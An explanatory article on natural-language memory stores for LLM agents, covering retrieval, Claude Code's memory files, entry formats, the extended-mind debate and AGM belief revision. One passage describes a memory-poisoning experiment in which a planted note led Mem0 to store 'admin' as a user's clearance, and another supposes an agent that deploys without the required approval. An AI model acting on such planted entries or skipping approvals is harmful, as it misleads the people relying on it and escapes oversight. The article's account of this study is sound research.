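# Natural-language memory stores for LLM agents: how they hold, revise and lose track of beliefs

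## What a memory store is and how an agent uses it

A memory store is text that an AI agent keeps outside its language model, rereads in later sessions and can edit. Most of it consists of sentences or short notes in ordinary language, such as a user's preference, the location of a file or a lesson from a failed attempt. Developers add memory stores to coding assistants, personal assistants and customer-support agents because the model by itself retains no information between sessions.

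A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and produces a continuation, one token at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the continuation. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so anything specific to the current task has to reach the model as input. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) uses "context" to mean the tokens a model has available when it generates output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

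An agent is a program built around such a model. It gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model's output calls for (running a command, editing a file, searching the web), adds the results to the context and repeats until the task is done. A session is one such stretch of work, and its transcript is the unedited log of messages, actions and tool outputs. The context is lost when the session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design, in which the agent finishes its task and resets, discarding its observations, the tool outputs it relied on and the sub-goals it gave up. The next session starts with the same weights and a new context.

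Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase day after day with no memory of earlier sessions. Every Monday it again works out the directory layout, reads the same introductory file, and tries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. To prevent this, something outside the model has to save a note that the fix failed and put it back into the context on Monday. The saved text is the store, and each record in it is an entry.

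### What the definition leaves out

People also use "memory" for other things that language models do. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reserves the term for knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Anthropic's definition excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and compaction (summarizing a long conversation so that it can continue).

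Further training changes a model's weights, which affects everyone who uses the retrained model and leaves no line of text that a user could find and delete. A memory store affects only the agents that read it, and anyone with a text editor can change it.

An agent can use what it learns in a conversation without saving it, because the text is still in its context. If a user mentions that the tests require a local database, the agent can act on that until the session closes. If the memory store has no entry for this requirement, the user has to mention it again in the next session.

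Compaction is more like a memory store, since it also produces a text about the past. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, software replaces the older turns with a summary. The difference is visible in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where users can keep standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the software rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after a compaction and puts it back into the context. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be lost. However, the summary would become an entry in a store if the software saved it and a later session read it.

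Stores also share much of their machinery with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in a collection of documents to help a model answer a question. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, describe RAG as typically read-only, with a collection that stays the same between queries. An agent with a store writes the collection itself, from its own observations and actions, so it can record a misreading and later retrieve it as a source.

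### The loop of writing and reading

Du puts the whole arrangement into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the content of the store at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the new input, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. The function $R$ fetches whatever in the store is relevant to that input. The model, written $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, takes the input, the fetched text and the current goals $g_t$, and produces an action $a_t$. In the second equation, the function $U$ updates the store using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any signal $r_t$ of success or failure.

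The weights $\theta$ have no time index, so nothing in this loop retrains the model. $M$ appears in both equations because the store and the agent's actions affect each other. Du concludes from this that one bad write can contaminate many later steps.

Zhou and colleagues divide the loop into four modules, *Learning to Remember* (2026) divides it into five operations and *Agent Memory* (2026) into seven stages, but the order of events is much the same in each. Write time is when an agent makes or changes an entry, and read time, which may be weeks later, is when it fetches one to answer or act.

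The loop starts with extraction, the choice of what to take from the session. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) describes systems that archive the raw messages with their timestamps, prompt a model for a summary or keywords, or break the text into subject-predicate-object triples such as (staging, uses, db-2). A raw archive keeps everything, so the sorting happens at read time. A model writing a summary has to judge what will matter before anyone knows the next task.

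The software then writes the result to a file or database. Systems choose what to store in different ways. Du distinguishes fixed rules ("summarize every *n* turns"), models that call a tool to save something, and models trained by reinforcement learning to manage their store. Fixed rules are predictable and easy to debug, but they ignore the situation. When the model chooses, the quality of the store depends on how well the model follows instructions.

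Indexing prepares the entries for search. A keyword index lists the entries in which each word occurs, and a common ranking formula, BM25, favours entries that share words with the query, giving rare words more weight. The main alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare a query $q$ with an entry $e$, the software can compute the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

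$$\cos(q,e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

and return the entries with the highest values.

Keyword search and embedding search fail on different queries. Suppose the store contains "Dana must approve deployments" and the user asks who has to OK a rollout. The question and the entry share no words, so a keyword search finds nothing, while an embedding search probably succeeds. Keyword search is safer for an exact name such as "db-2", because the embeddings of "staging uses db-2" and "staging uses db-5" may hardly differ. Many systems combine the two methods, though neither measures whether an entry is true.

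The user's words can also make a poor search query. Du gives the example of "Why did that crash?", where the useful record is a log from two sessions ago that may not resemble the question. Some systems have the model rewrite the query first. Others give the model search as a tool and let it decide when to search and whether it has found enough. A simpler design skips search and loads a fixed file at the start of every session.

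Whatever the method, the fetched text ends up in the context beside the user's request and the developer's instructions, and the model generates its next action from all of them. An entry can affect the agent only in this way, so an entry that no session reads has no effect. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the model treats memory files as context, not as enforced configuration, and may pick arbitrarily between two instructions that contradict each other. To guarantee that an action is blocked, a user has to use a hook, which is a command that the software runs at a set point regardless of what the model outputs.

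After acting, the agent may add, change or delete entries. A separate process can also make these changes between sessions, which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls dreaming. *Agent Memory* reports that this maintenance is often weak or missing, so entries accumulate with no rule for keeping them current or removing them.

### Claude Code's automatic memory

Claude Code keeps its store as plain text files, which makes the loop unusually easy to inspect. The user writes `CLAUDE.md`, and the model writes a set of notes for itself, which Anthropic calls auto memory. Auto memory is on by default. Each project gets a directory on the user's machine, which holds a topic file for each memory, with a name like `feedback_testing.md`, and an index, `MEMORY.md`, with one line per memory. The four types of note cover the user, the user's corrections, the project, and where to find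 information outside the project. The model is supposed to leave out anything it could work out from the code.

At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or the first 25 KB of its memory index, MEMORY.md, whichever is shorter. If lines average more than about 125 characters, the size limit is reached first. The rest of the index stays out of the context, as does each topic file until the model opens it with its ordinary file tools. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's article on memory, describes the general idea as a short text that the software supplies at the start of each session, with pointers to detail that the agent reads when needed.

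If an index has grown to 260 short lines, the next session starts with only 200 of them. The other 60 memories are still on disk, and a user can see them all in the directory, but the model no longer receives the index lines that would normally point it to them.

To prevent this, the software measures MEMORY.md each time the model writes to it. When the file nears a limit, the software prompts the model to trim the index by moving longer notes into topic files and combining or deleting outdated entries. A write that takes the file past the limit still goes through, but the model then gets an error message with an instruction to rewrite the index. The reading limit can therefore lead the model to edit the store even when nothing in the project has changed.

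Users can read, edit or delete any of these files. The command `/memory` opens them, and `/context` lists the memory files that the current session loaded. If a note has a header, Claude Code records there when the model last wrote the note, so the user and the model can see how old it is. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a retention period but keeps memory files until the user or the model removes them, so a note can remain after the transcript it came from is gone.

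### Where the design came from

Two projects from 2023 set the pattern. Generative Agents, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, simulated a small town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. It stored each character's observations as sentences, each with a timestamp, an importance score and an embedding for search. The characters drew more general reflections from these records and used them to plan. In MemGPT, by Charles Packer and colleagues, the model calls tools to move text between its context window and outside storage, an idea borrowed from the way operating systems move data between a computer's small working memory and its much larger disk. Claude Code's short index and separate topic files divide memory in a similar way.

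### A store with four entries

A small invented case makes it easier to follow what can happen to a store. A software agent helps a team test and deploy an application. "Staging" is the team's rehearsal copy of the system, where changes run before they reach customers. After some weeks the agent's store holds four entries:

| Entry | Text | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Staging uses database db-2 | The agent read it in a configuration file on 3 March |
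| E2 | Dana must approve deployments | The user said so |
| E3 | Tests fail on Fridays because of the backup job | The agent's guess |
| E4 | The nightly export reads from db-2 | The agent inferred it from E1 |

All four sentences are short, definite and in the present tense, so a reader who saw only the middle column could not tell that one of them is a guess. A store might not keep the information in the right-hand column.

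Later, somebody edits the configuration file so that it names db-5. The store doesn't change, because no program connects it to the file. In the next session, a user asks the agent to load test data into staging. The agent fetches E1 and, unless it opens the configuration file first, sends the data to db-2. If the file is in the project, an agent that followed Claude Code's rule to leave out what the code already shows would probably never have saved E1, and would have had to look up the name each time.

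If the agent does open the file, it has "db-2" and "db-5" in its context together and has to decide what to do about E1. E4 is harder to handle because it came from E1 but its text does not mention staging, so a keyword search for "staging" or "db-5" will miss it. The new configuration also does not show whether E4 is false. The export may have moved to db-5 along with staging, or it may still read from db-2, in which case E4 is true but the agent's original reason for believing it no longer holds.

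## What an entry looks like, and in what sense it is a belief

E1, "Staging uses database db-2", is a plain sentence, but software can hold the same information in other forms. The choice matters because every later operation on the entry, from searching to correcting, has only the saved form to work with. Five forms are common:

| Form | E1 in that form |
|---|---|
| Free sentence | Staging uses database db-2 |
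| Line in a notes file | Under the heading "Facts and Knowledge": Staging uses database db-2 |
| Triple | (staging, uses_database, db-2) |
| Value in a fixed slot | staging.database = "db-2" |
| Typed entry | type: world fact; text: "Staging uses database db-2"; mentioned: 3 March |

E1 is an easy case because it is short, positive and unconditional. The entry "Staging probably doesn't use db-2 while the Friday backup runs" is harder because it contains a hedge, a negation and a condition.

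### Free sentences

A free sentence can hold all of that, but nothing forces the model to write it all down. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how hearsay turns into confident entries, compares two instructions for the extraction step. The default instruction asks for durable facts as short standalone statements that a later agent can rely on. The alternative also tells the model to keep hedges such as "probably" or "a user mentioned" and never to make a tentative claim sound more certain. Under the default, a user's "I think staging is on db-2" could easily become E1.

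The sentence also has to make sense outside the conversation. An agent that later retrieves "It moved there last Friday" can't tell from the sentence what moved, where it went or which Friday was meant. *AtomMem* (2026) therefore extracts what it calls atomic facts, each a minimal, self-contained statement of one proposition, with pronouns and relative dates replaced by what they refer to.

Other designers prefer longer entries. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system, Hindsight, that extracts only two to five facts from a conversation. In the paper's example, two people choose a name for a party playlist. Five fragments record the suggestions and the result, while one narrative paragraph also records the reasons. But a paragraph is harder to correct, since one clause can become false while the rest stays true. Extraction discards detail at either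 length, and *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) points out that the loss is permanent if nobody keeps the original dialogue.

### Sections of a notes file

An agent can use headings to record how it regards a sentence without changing the sentence. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, gave agents a private file with the sections "Goals and Plans", "Facts and Knowledge" and "Active Notes", the last for observations, hypotheses and intermediate reasoning. E1 and E2 would go under facts, and E3, the guess about the backup job, under active notes. Their file lasts for one conversation, but the same layout would work between sessions.

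Hangman is a useful test because the host has to choose a secret word and stick to it. Standard chat interfaces discard a model's private reasoning between turns, so a word held only there is lost by the next guess. After four turns, the experimenters split the conversation into identical copies. In one copy they asked for the word. In each of the others they asked whether it was a given candidate, and the five candidates included the word just revealed. The agent passed if it confirmed only the revealed word and had not leaked it earlier. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B passed 12% of 50 games without notes, and 98% when a separate step rewrote the notes file after every turn. With Mem0, a system that extracts facts from the conversation, it passed 6%. Mem0's sample entries included the user's wish to guess the letter "h", but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation.

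In one sample file, the line "Secret word: planet" appears under "Facts and Knowledge", a heading that covers both what the agent decides and what it discovers. The agent chose the secret word, so it can't be wrong about it in the way it can be wrong about db-2.

The study also compared ways of editing the file. An overwrite command replaces the whole text. Append and delete commands add or remove lines in one section. A patch command removes and adds listed lines, and a replace command swaps one exact piece of text for another. Finer control did not help the weaker models much. With the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, the agent that rewrote its notes every turn passed 76% of Hangman games with overwrite, 56% with append and delete, and 30% with patch and replace.

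All these commands operate on text, so an edit meant for one entry can also change another that contains the same name. By default, the replace command changes one occurrence and fails if the target string appears more than once. Suppose the agent learns about the new configuration and tries to replace "db-2" with "db-5". The string occurs in both E1 and E4, so the command fails. If the agent then allows two replacements, E4 becomes "The nightly export reads from db-5", which nobody has checked. Using the whole of E1 as the target avoids this.

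### Triples and slots

Zhou and colleagues cite Zep and a graph version of Mem0 as examples of systems that store triples. In these systems, a model picks the middle term, the relation, from a predefined list that includes LIVES_IN and WORKS_AT. Because the relation names are fixed, an ordinary program can find every entry with the subject "staging" and the relation "uses_database" without needing a model to interpret sentences.

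The harder sentence doesn't fit in a bare triple, which has no place for "probably", "doesn't" or "while". *NeuSymMS* (2026), a system that combines a language model with symbolic processing, puts negation into the name of the relation, as in "no_longer_has" or "stopped". It also gives each triple a scope and a confidence value, which can represent "probably" as a number. But a program treats "no_longer_uses" as just another name until a developer writes a rule that it cancels "uses", and there is still no place for the condition about the backup. Writing E3 as (backup_job, causes, test_failures) also leaves out the Fridays.

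A slot goes further and fixes in advance which questions the store can answer. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues for this design. Ordinary text mixes facts with explanations, hypotheticals and retractions, so a model has to interpret it at every read, whereas looking up a value gives the same answer each time. An empty slot is also easy to notice, unlike a missing sentence. If production.database is blank, the agent can see that it has to ask.

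This is a good argument about reading from the store, but it doesn't cover writing to it. A model still has to fill the slot from a conversation. If it mistakes "suppose we moved staging to db-5" for a report, every lookup will return the wrong database. Information that has no slot is lost. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) finds the same trade-off in triples with a fixed schema (a predefined set of record fields and relations), which support targeted reads but can represent only what the schema covers.

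### Typed entries

Hindsight keeps the free text and adds a label for the kind of claim. In the 2025 design by Latimer and colleagues, every entry belongs to one of four groups:

- World facts concern the outside world, for example where Alice works.
- Experiences are the agent's own actions, in the first person ("I recommended Yosemite National Park to Alice for hiking").
- Opinions are the agent's judgments, each with a confidence score, such as 0.85 for the view that Python is better for data science.
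- Observations are neutral summaries of a person or thing, which a model writes from the underlying facts.

The labels are meant to let developers and users distinguish what the agent knows from what it believes. E1 becomes a world fact, and E3 becomes an opinion, "I think tests fail on Fridays because of the backup job". The harder sentence also fits, because the label is added without changing its wording.

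This scheme can hide errors, because a language model assigns the labels according to the kind of statement, and only opinions carry a score. If the agent misread the configuration file, the error would be stored as a world fact, without a score. Hindsight's current documentation defines a world fact as an objective claim that the system was told, which would include a user's mistake. The difference between observations and opinions is also slight. The 2025 prompt for writing observations lists "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach" as a good example, and "John seems like a good person" as an opinion to avoid.

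On LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, a 20-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 39.0% with the whole history in its context and 83.6% with Hindsight. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating facts from opinions, because extraction, storage and search all changed together and the questions test factual recall.

Hindsight's developers later removed opinions and their confidence scores in version 0.4.0, as announced in the release note *Agent memory that learns*. The upgrade deleted the old opinions, kept the raw facts, and used them to generate new observations that link to their supporting facts. In 2025, observations were the neutral alternative to beliefs, but the current documentation describes an observation as a belief consolidated from many facts.

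### Data attached to an entry

Any of these forms can carry additional data. Later operations need at least the following fields:

| Field | Value for E1 | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Configuration file, read by the agent | The agent can't recheck the claim or distinguish a reading from a guess |
| Time observed | 3 March | Nobody can judge how old the evidence is |
| Time valid | Start unknown, no known end | Past facts look current, and questions about earlier dates get wrong answers |
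| Confidence | High | A guess weighs as much as a direct reading |
| Scope | This project's staging system | The agent applies the entry to production or to another project |
| Status | In force | A search returns a retired entry as if it still held |

The two times are easy to confuse. The agent read the file on 3 March, but staging may have used db-2 since January. Hindsight's 2025 design has separate fields for them, in a record of the form

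$$f = (u, b, t, v, \tau_s, \tau_e, \tau_m, \ell, c, x).$$

Here $u$ identifies the entry, $b$ identifies the store, $t$ is the text and $v$ is its embedding. The event started at $\tau_s$ and ended at $\tau_e$, and someone mentioned it at $\tau_m$. The type is $\ell$, the optional confidence is $c$, and $x$ holds other metadata, such as how often the agent has used the entry. Even this detailed record has no separate field for the source or the status.

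An entry that doesn't record its source can mislead later agents. In one experiment in *Manufactured Confidence*, an attacker put an ordinary-looking note about a user named Alice into a conversation, and Mem0 stored "admin" as a fact about Alice's clearance in all ten attempts in each run. A later agent that decides on Alice's access requests can't discount the claim if nothing shows where it came from. Sources also help developers find faults. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) uses the locations of evidence in the dialogue to count how much of the evidence needed for the test questions never reached the store, which separates extraction failures from search failures.

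An entry can be true but outside its scope for the task at hand. *SHIELDA* (2025), a classification of errors in agent workflows, distinguishes outdated memories from correct ones that an agent applies to the wrong task. Checking whether E1 is still true won't stop an agent from using it in another team's project. *RaMem* (2026) calls the loss of the conditions under which an entry applies "context collapse". One remedy is to store these conditions in separate fields. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a lesson from experience consists of a rule, a scope, and the fields use_when and avoid_when. A rule for the staging team could be "load test data into db-2", with "the target is staging" under use_when and "the Friday backup is running" under avoid_when.

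The fields still have to be kept up to date. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of graph-based stores, notes that metadata can separate current entries from historical ones but doesn't ensure that updates spread correctly. Marking E1 as retired does nothing about E4 unless the store also records that E4 came from E1.

### Otto's notebook

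People often describe a store's entries as what the agent "believes". Philosophers had already asked whether a written note can be a belief, and the standard example comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for Inga.

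Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They say this adds a needless step to every explanation of his behaviour, since he uses the notebook constantly. They answer the objection that someone could take the notebook away by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men differ in belief although nothing inside their heads differs. The philosopher Brie Gertler, a critic, considers this claim about beliefs more contentious than Clark and Chalmers' other claim, that a process such as calculation can extend outside the head.

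Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the case convincing. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get the information directly and easily, and he accepts it automatically when he finds it. The information is also there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They doubt that this last feature is necessary, because a person could perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering.

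Agents meet these conditions unevenly. A short file that loads at the start of every session comes close to Otto's constant use, while a store that depends on search may fail to return the relevant entry. That possibility weakens the argument from simplicity. For Otto, mentioning the notebook adds nothing to the explanation, but a developer who wants to know why an agent sent data to db-2 has to check whether it retrieved E1. An agent also accepts an entry less automatically than Otto does, because the entry is only one part of its context. And the agent may never have endorsed the entry, since a separate extraction step may have written it or an attacker may have planted it. If belief doesn't require past endorsement, an agent that reliably acts on a planted entry believes it.

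Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that a store's contribution to performance is not internalized learning, because the model's weights don't change. Their argument about learning doesn't settle whether an entry is a belief. On Clark and Chalmers's account, information is a belief because of the role it plays, regardless of where it is stored.

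### Hard cases

Suppose no deployment comes up for a month, so no session fetches E2, the rule that Dana must approve deployments. The agent can still believe the rule during that month, just as Inga had her belief about the museum when she wasn't thinking about it. Whether it does depends on what would happen if a deployment came up. If the agent would find E2 and ask Dana, its case is like Inga's. But if E2's line falls beyond the part of the index that the software loads, and nothing else leads the model to the entry, then E2 is only stored text, not a belief.

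An agent may also fetch E2 and deploy without asking. If it does so regularly, it doesn't, in the relevant sense, believe that it needs Dana's approval, even though the log records that E2 was in its context. But an agent can be right not to act on an entry. For example, an agent with both E1 and the new configuration file in its context should send the data to db-5.

It is harder to say what an agent believes when an entry quotes someone. Given the entry "Omar thinks staging has moved to db-5", an agent that checks the file before acting treats the entry as information about Omar, while an agent that uses db-5 without checking has adopted Omar's view. The entry is the same in both cases, so its text doesn't determine which belief the agent has. If an extraction step shortens it to "Staging has moved to db-5", the agent can no longer treat it as a quotation in later sessions.

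A hypothesis noted for testing raises the same difficulty. An agent that moves the backup job for one week to see whether Friday's tests pass is testing E3, but if it stops running tests on Fridays, it is relying on E3. In the tool descriptions of Baldelli and colleagues, an agent changes "Hypothesis: caching is the bottleneck" to "Hypothesis (confirmed)". In the example for the patch command, the agent also adds the evidence, a profiler result that puts 45% of the time in the cache layer. In the example for the replace command, it adds only the word "confirmed". Replace requires a one-sentence explanation, but the explanation is stored in usage data, not the notes.

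Finally, a store may contain both "Staging uses db-2" and "Staging uses db-5". If the agent acts on one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, there may be no fact about which it believes. Clark and Chalmers accept that intermediate cases can be indeterminate. The conflict may also be only apparent. Nguyen and colleagues describe seemingly contradictory entries that both hold, in different contexts. If the team has one staging system in Europe and another in America, both entries may be true but missing the region they apply to.

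### Stored memory and operative belief

In all of these cases, the text of the entry does not determine what the agent will do. *Operative Contexts*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes stored memory from operative context, the information that guides an agent's behaviour. The two can differ without the user noticing. The paper proposes stress tests of how agents revise conflicting information, keep information within its proper scope, select what a task requires and preserve uncertainty.

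The information that guides an agent's behaviour may come from outside the store. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs may be spread over explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters. An agent might use db-2 because of E1, because it has just read the file, or because the user mentioned the name a minute ago.

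The case of Twin Otto suggests a way to find out. Keep the model, the request and everything else the same, and change only the entry. In the notation of Du's equations, let $M_{e \to e'}$ be the store $M$ with entry $e$ changed to $e'$. The entry makes a difference to the action on input $x$ if

$$\pi_\theta(x, R(M, x), g) \neq \pi_\theta(x, R(M_{e \to e'}, x), g).$$

Suppose a tester changes "db-2" in E1 to "db-7". If the agent now sends the test data to db-7, it was acting on E1 as true. If it still sends the data to db-2, it has the name from somewhere else. The action has to change in the way that would make sense if the new entry were true. Other changes in behaviour aren't sufficient, since an agent might respond to a suspicious entry by checking the file. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the comparison needs many runs with each version of the entry.

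As a working definition, an agent has an operative belief that *p* in a given kind of situation if the information that guides its actions there leads it to act in a way that would make sense if *p* were true. A stored entry expresses an operative belief when the agent's actions depend on the entry in this way. The definition applies whether or not the agent is conscious. For example, an agent that always opens the configuration file before loading data has the operative belief that staging uses db-5, even while E1 remains in its store.

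## Correcting a mistake and recording a change: what belief revision theory says

An agent that finds db-5 in the configuration file still has E1, "Staging uses database db-2", in its store and must decide what to do with it. Logicians studied this kind of decision long before language models existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the field grew out of programmers' procedures for updating databases and philosophers' work on rational changes of mind. Its standard model, AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and is named after their initials.

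### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, that already contains everything that follows logically from it. If $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ stands for all the logical consequences of a set $A$, then $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$. Logicians call such a set a belief set. The model has three ways to change one:

- Expansion, $K + p$, adds the sentence $p$ and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
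- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$, along with enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision, $K \ast p$, adds $p$ and removes enough old sentences to keep the result consistent.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), a study of how models respond when supporting evidence is withdrawn, describes contraction as removing a belief without asserting its negation. For example, if the agent learns that E3, the entry blaming the backup job for Friday's test failures, was only a guess, it can drop E3 without concluding that the backup job didn't cause them.

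Revision combines the other two operations. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines it as

$$K \ast p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

To accept that staging does not use db-2, the agent first gives up the belief that it does, then adds the new sentence.

AGM doesn't give a procedure for choosing what to remove. It gives postulates, which are conditions that any rational revision should meet. Six of them are basic:

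| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \ast p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \ast p)$ | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | $p \in K \ast p$ | The agent accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | $K \ast p \subseteq K + p$ | Revision adds nothing that plain expansion would not add |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K \ast p = K + p$ | Without a conflict, the agent discards nothing |
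| Consistency | $K \ast p$ is consistent if $p$ is | Accepting a coherent sentence never leaves a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K \ast p = K \ast q$ | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, deal with news that arrives in two parts. Together they require that if $q$ is compatible with $K \ast p$, then

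$$K \ast (p \wedge q) = (K \ast p) + q.$$

In other words, learning both parts at once should have the same effect as revising by one and then simply adding the other.

### Belief sets and belief bases

No store could hold a belief set, because a set that contains "Staging uses db-2" also contains "Staging uses db-2 or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" and infinitely many other sentences that follow from it. Levi defends the idealization by arguing that a belief set describes what someone is committed to believing, not what they actually have in mind.

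A belief base is a closer match for a memory store. It is a set of sentences, finite in practice, that need not contain everything that follows from it. Each sentence in the base is held without needing support from the others, but a belief that only follows from them is lost when its support is removed.

Two bases with the same consequences can therefore change in different ways when the same new information is added. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They make the same predictions until both learn that the party opposes the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

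The agent in the staging example inferred E4, about the nightly export, from E1, as Bob would, but stored it as a separate sentence, as Abe would. E4 therefore stays when E1 is removed. In belief base theory, a derived belief would have disappeared automatically, but only because the theory assumes that nobody has added it to the base.

Bases also represent contradictions better than belief sets do. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, the one containing every sentence. A base can contain both "Staging uses db-2" and "Staging does not use db-2" and still differ from other inconsistent bases. An agent can therefore add the new sentence first and remove the conflicting one afterwards, a common way to edit notes. If the session ends between the two steps, both sentences stay in the store.

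The two models disagree about a postulate for contraction called Recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p.$$

Recovery requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restores everything the agent believed before. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either. The standard construction of contraction satisfies Recovery on belief sets but not on belief bases.

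Relevance does Recovery's job for bases, which is to prevent unnecessary losses. Contracting a base $A$ by $p$ may remove a sentence $q$ only if $q$ helps to imply $p$. That is, there must be some $A' \subseteq A$, containing everything that survives the contraction, with

$$p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(A') \quad\text{and}\quad p \in \mathrm{Cn}(A' \cup \{q\}).$$

Core-Retainment is a weaker version that lets $A'$ be any subset of the base.

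### An example with three answers

Suppose a store contains two entries about databases:

- $r$: The export reads from whatever staging uses.
- $s$: Staging uses db-2.

Together they imply $e$, that the export reads from db-2. The agent then learns from the export's log that $e$ is false. It can't consistently keep both entries and add $\neg e$, so it has to contract by $e$ first.

AGM's method starts from the largest subsets of the base that don't imply $e$, which here are $\{r\}$ and $\{s\}$. A selection function picks the best of them, and the agent keeps the entries that all the selected subsets have in common. If the function picks both subsets, the agent keeps neither $r$ nor $s$, because the subsets have no entries in common.

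| Entries kept | Store afterwards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | $r$, $\neg e$ | Staging does not use db-2 |
| $s$ | $s$, $\neg e$ | The export does not always follow staging |
| Neither | $\neg e$ | Nothing about staging |

All three results are partial meet revisions, which AGM's postulates characterize. But the agent would act differently under each one if a user asked it to load test data into staging. With $s$ in the store, it would send the data to db-2. With $r$, it would look elsewhere, and with neither, it would have to find out where to send it.

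To choose, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, or how useful each is in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. On this view, laws of nature should usually be kept over single facts, because they explain more. That is a reason to keep $r$, which is general, but if the agent guessed $r$ and read $s$ in the configuration file, it has better evidence for $s$. The logic can use either ranking, but somebody has to supply it. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain such rankings from users, data or experts. It also notes that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, which makes exact computation infeasible for large applications.

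There is another possibility. Both entries may have been true when the agent wrote them, and staging may have moved to another database since.

### Being wrong and being out of date

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguish two kinds of change to a knowledge base in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter in a book that Gärdenfors edited. "Revision" incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same. "Update" brings the knowledge base into line with a world that has changed, as when an employer raises Joe's salary by 5%. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that AGM's postulates need drastic changes before they can describe update.

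In their example, a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table, the agent should revise its beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone says instead that a book has just been put on the table, the agent should update its beliefs without drawing that conclusion, because the magazine may already have been there.

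A change to a memory entry is a correction if the entry was wrong when the agent wrote it, and a supersession if the world has changed since then. Suppose the agent reads db-5 in the configuration file on 2 June. If it misread the file in March, E1 needs a correction, and any test data the agent loaded in April went to the wrong database. If somebody edited the file on 1 June, E1 needs a supersession, and the April data went to the right place. The new entry is "Staging uses db-5" in both cases, so an agent in a later session can't tell from that sentence alone whether to repair the April work.

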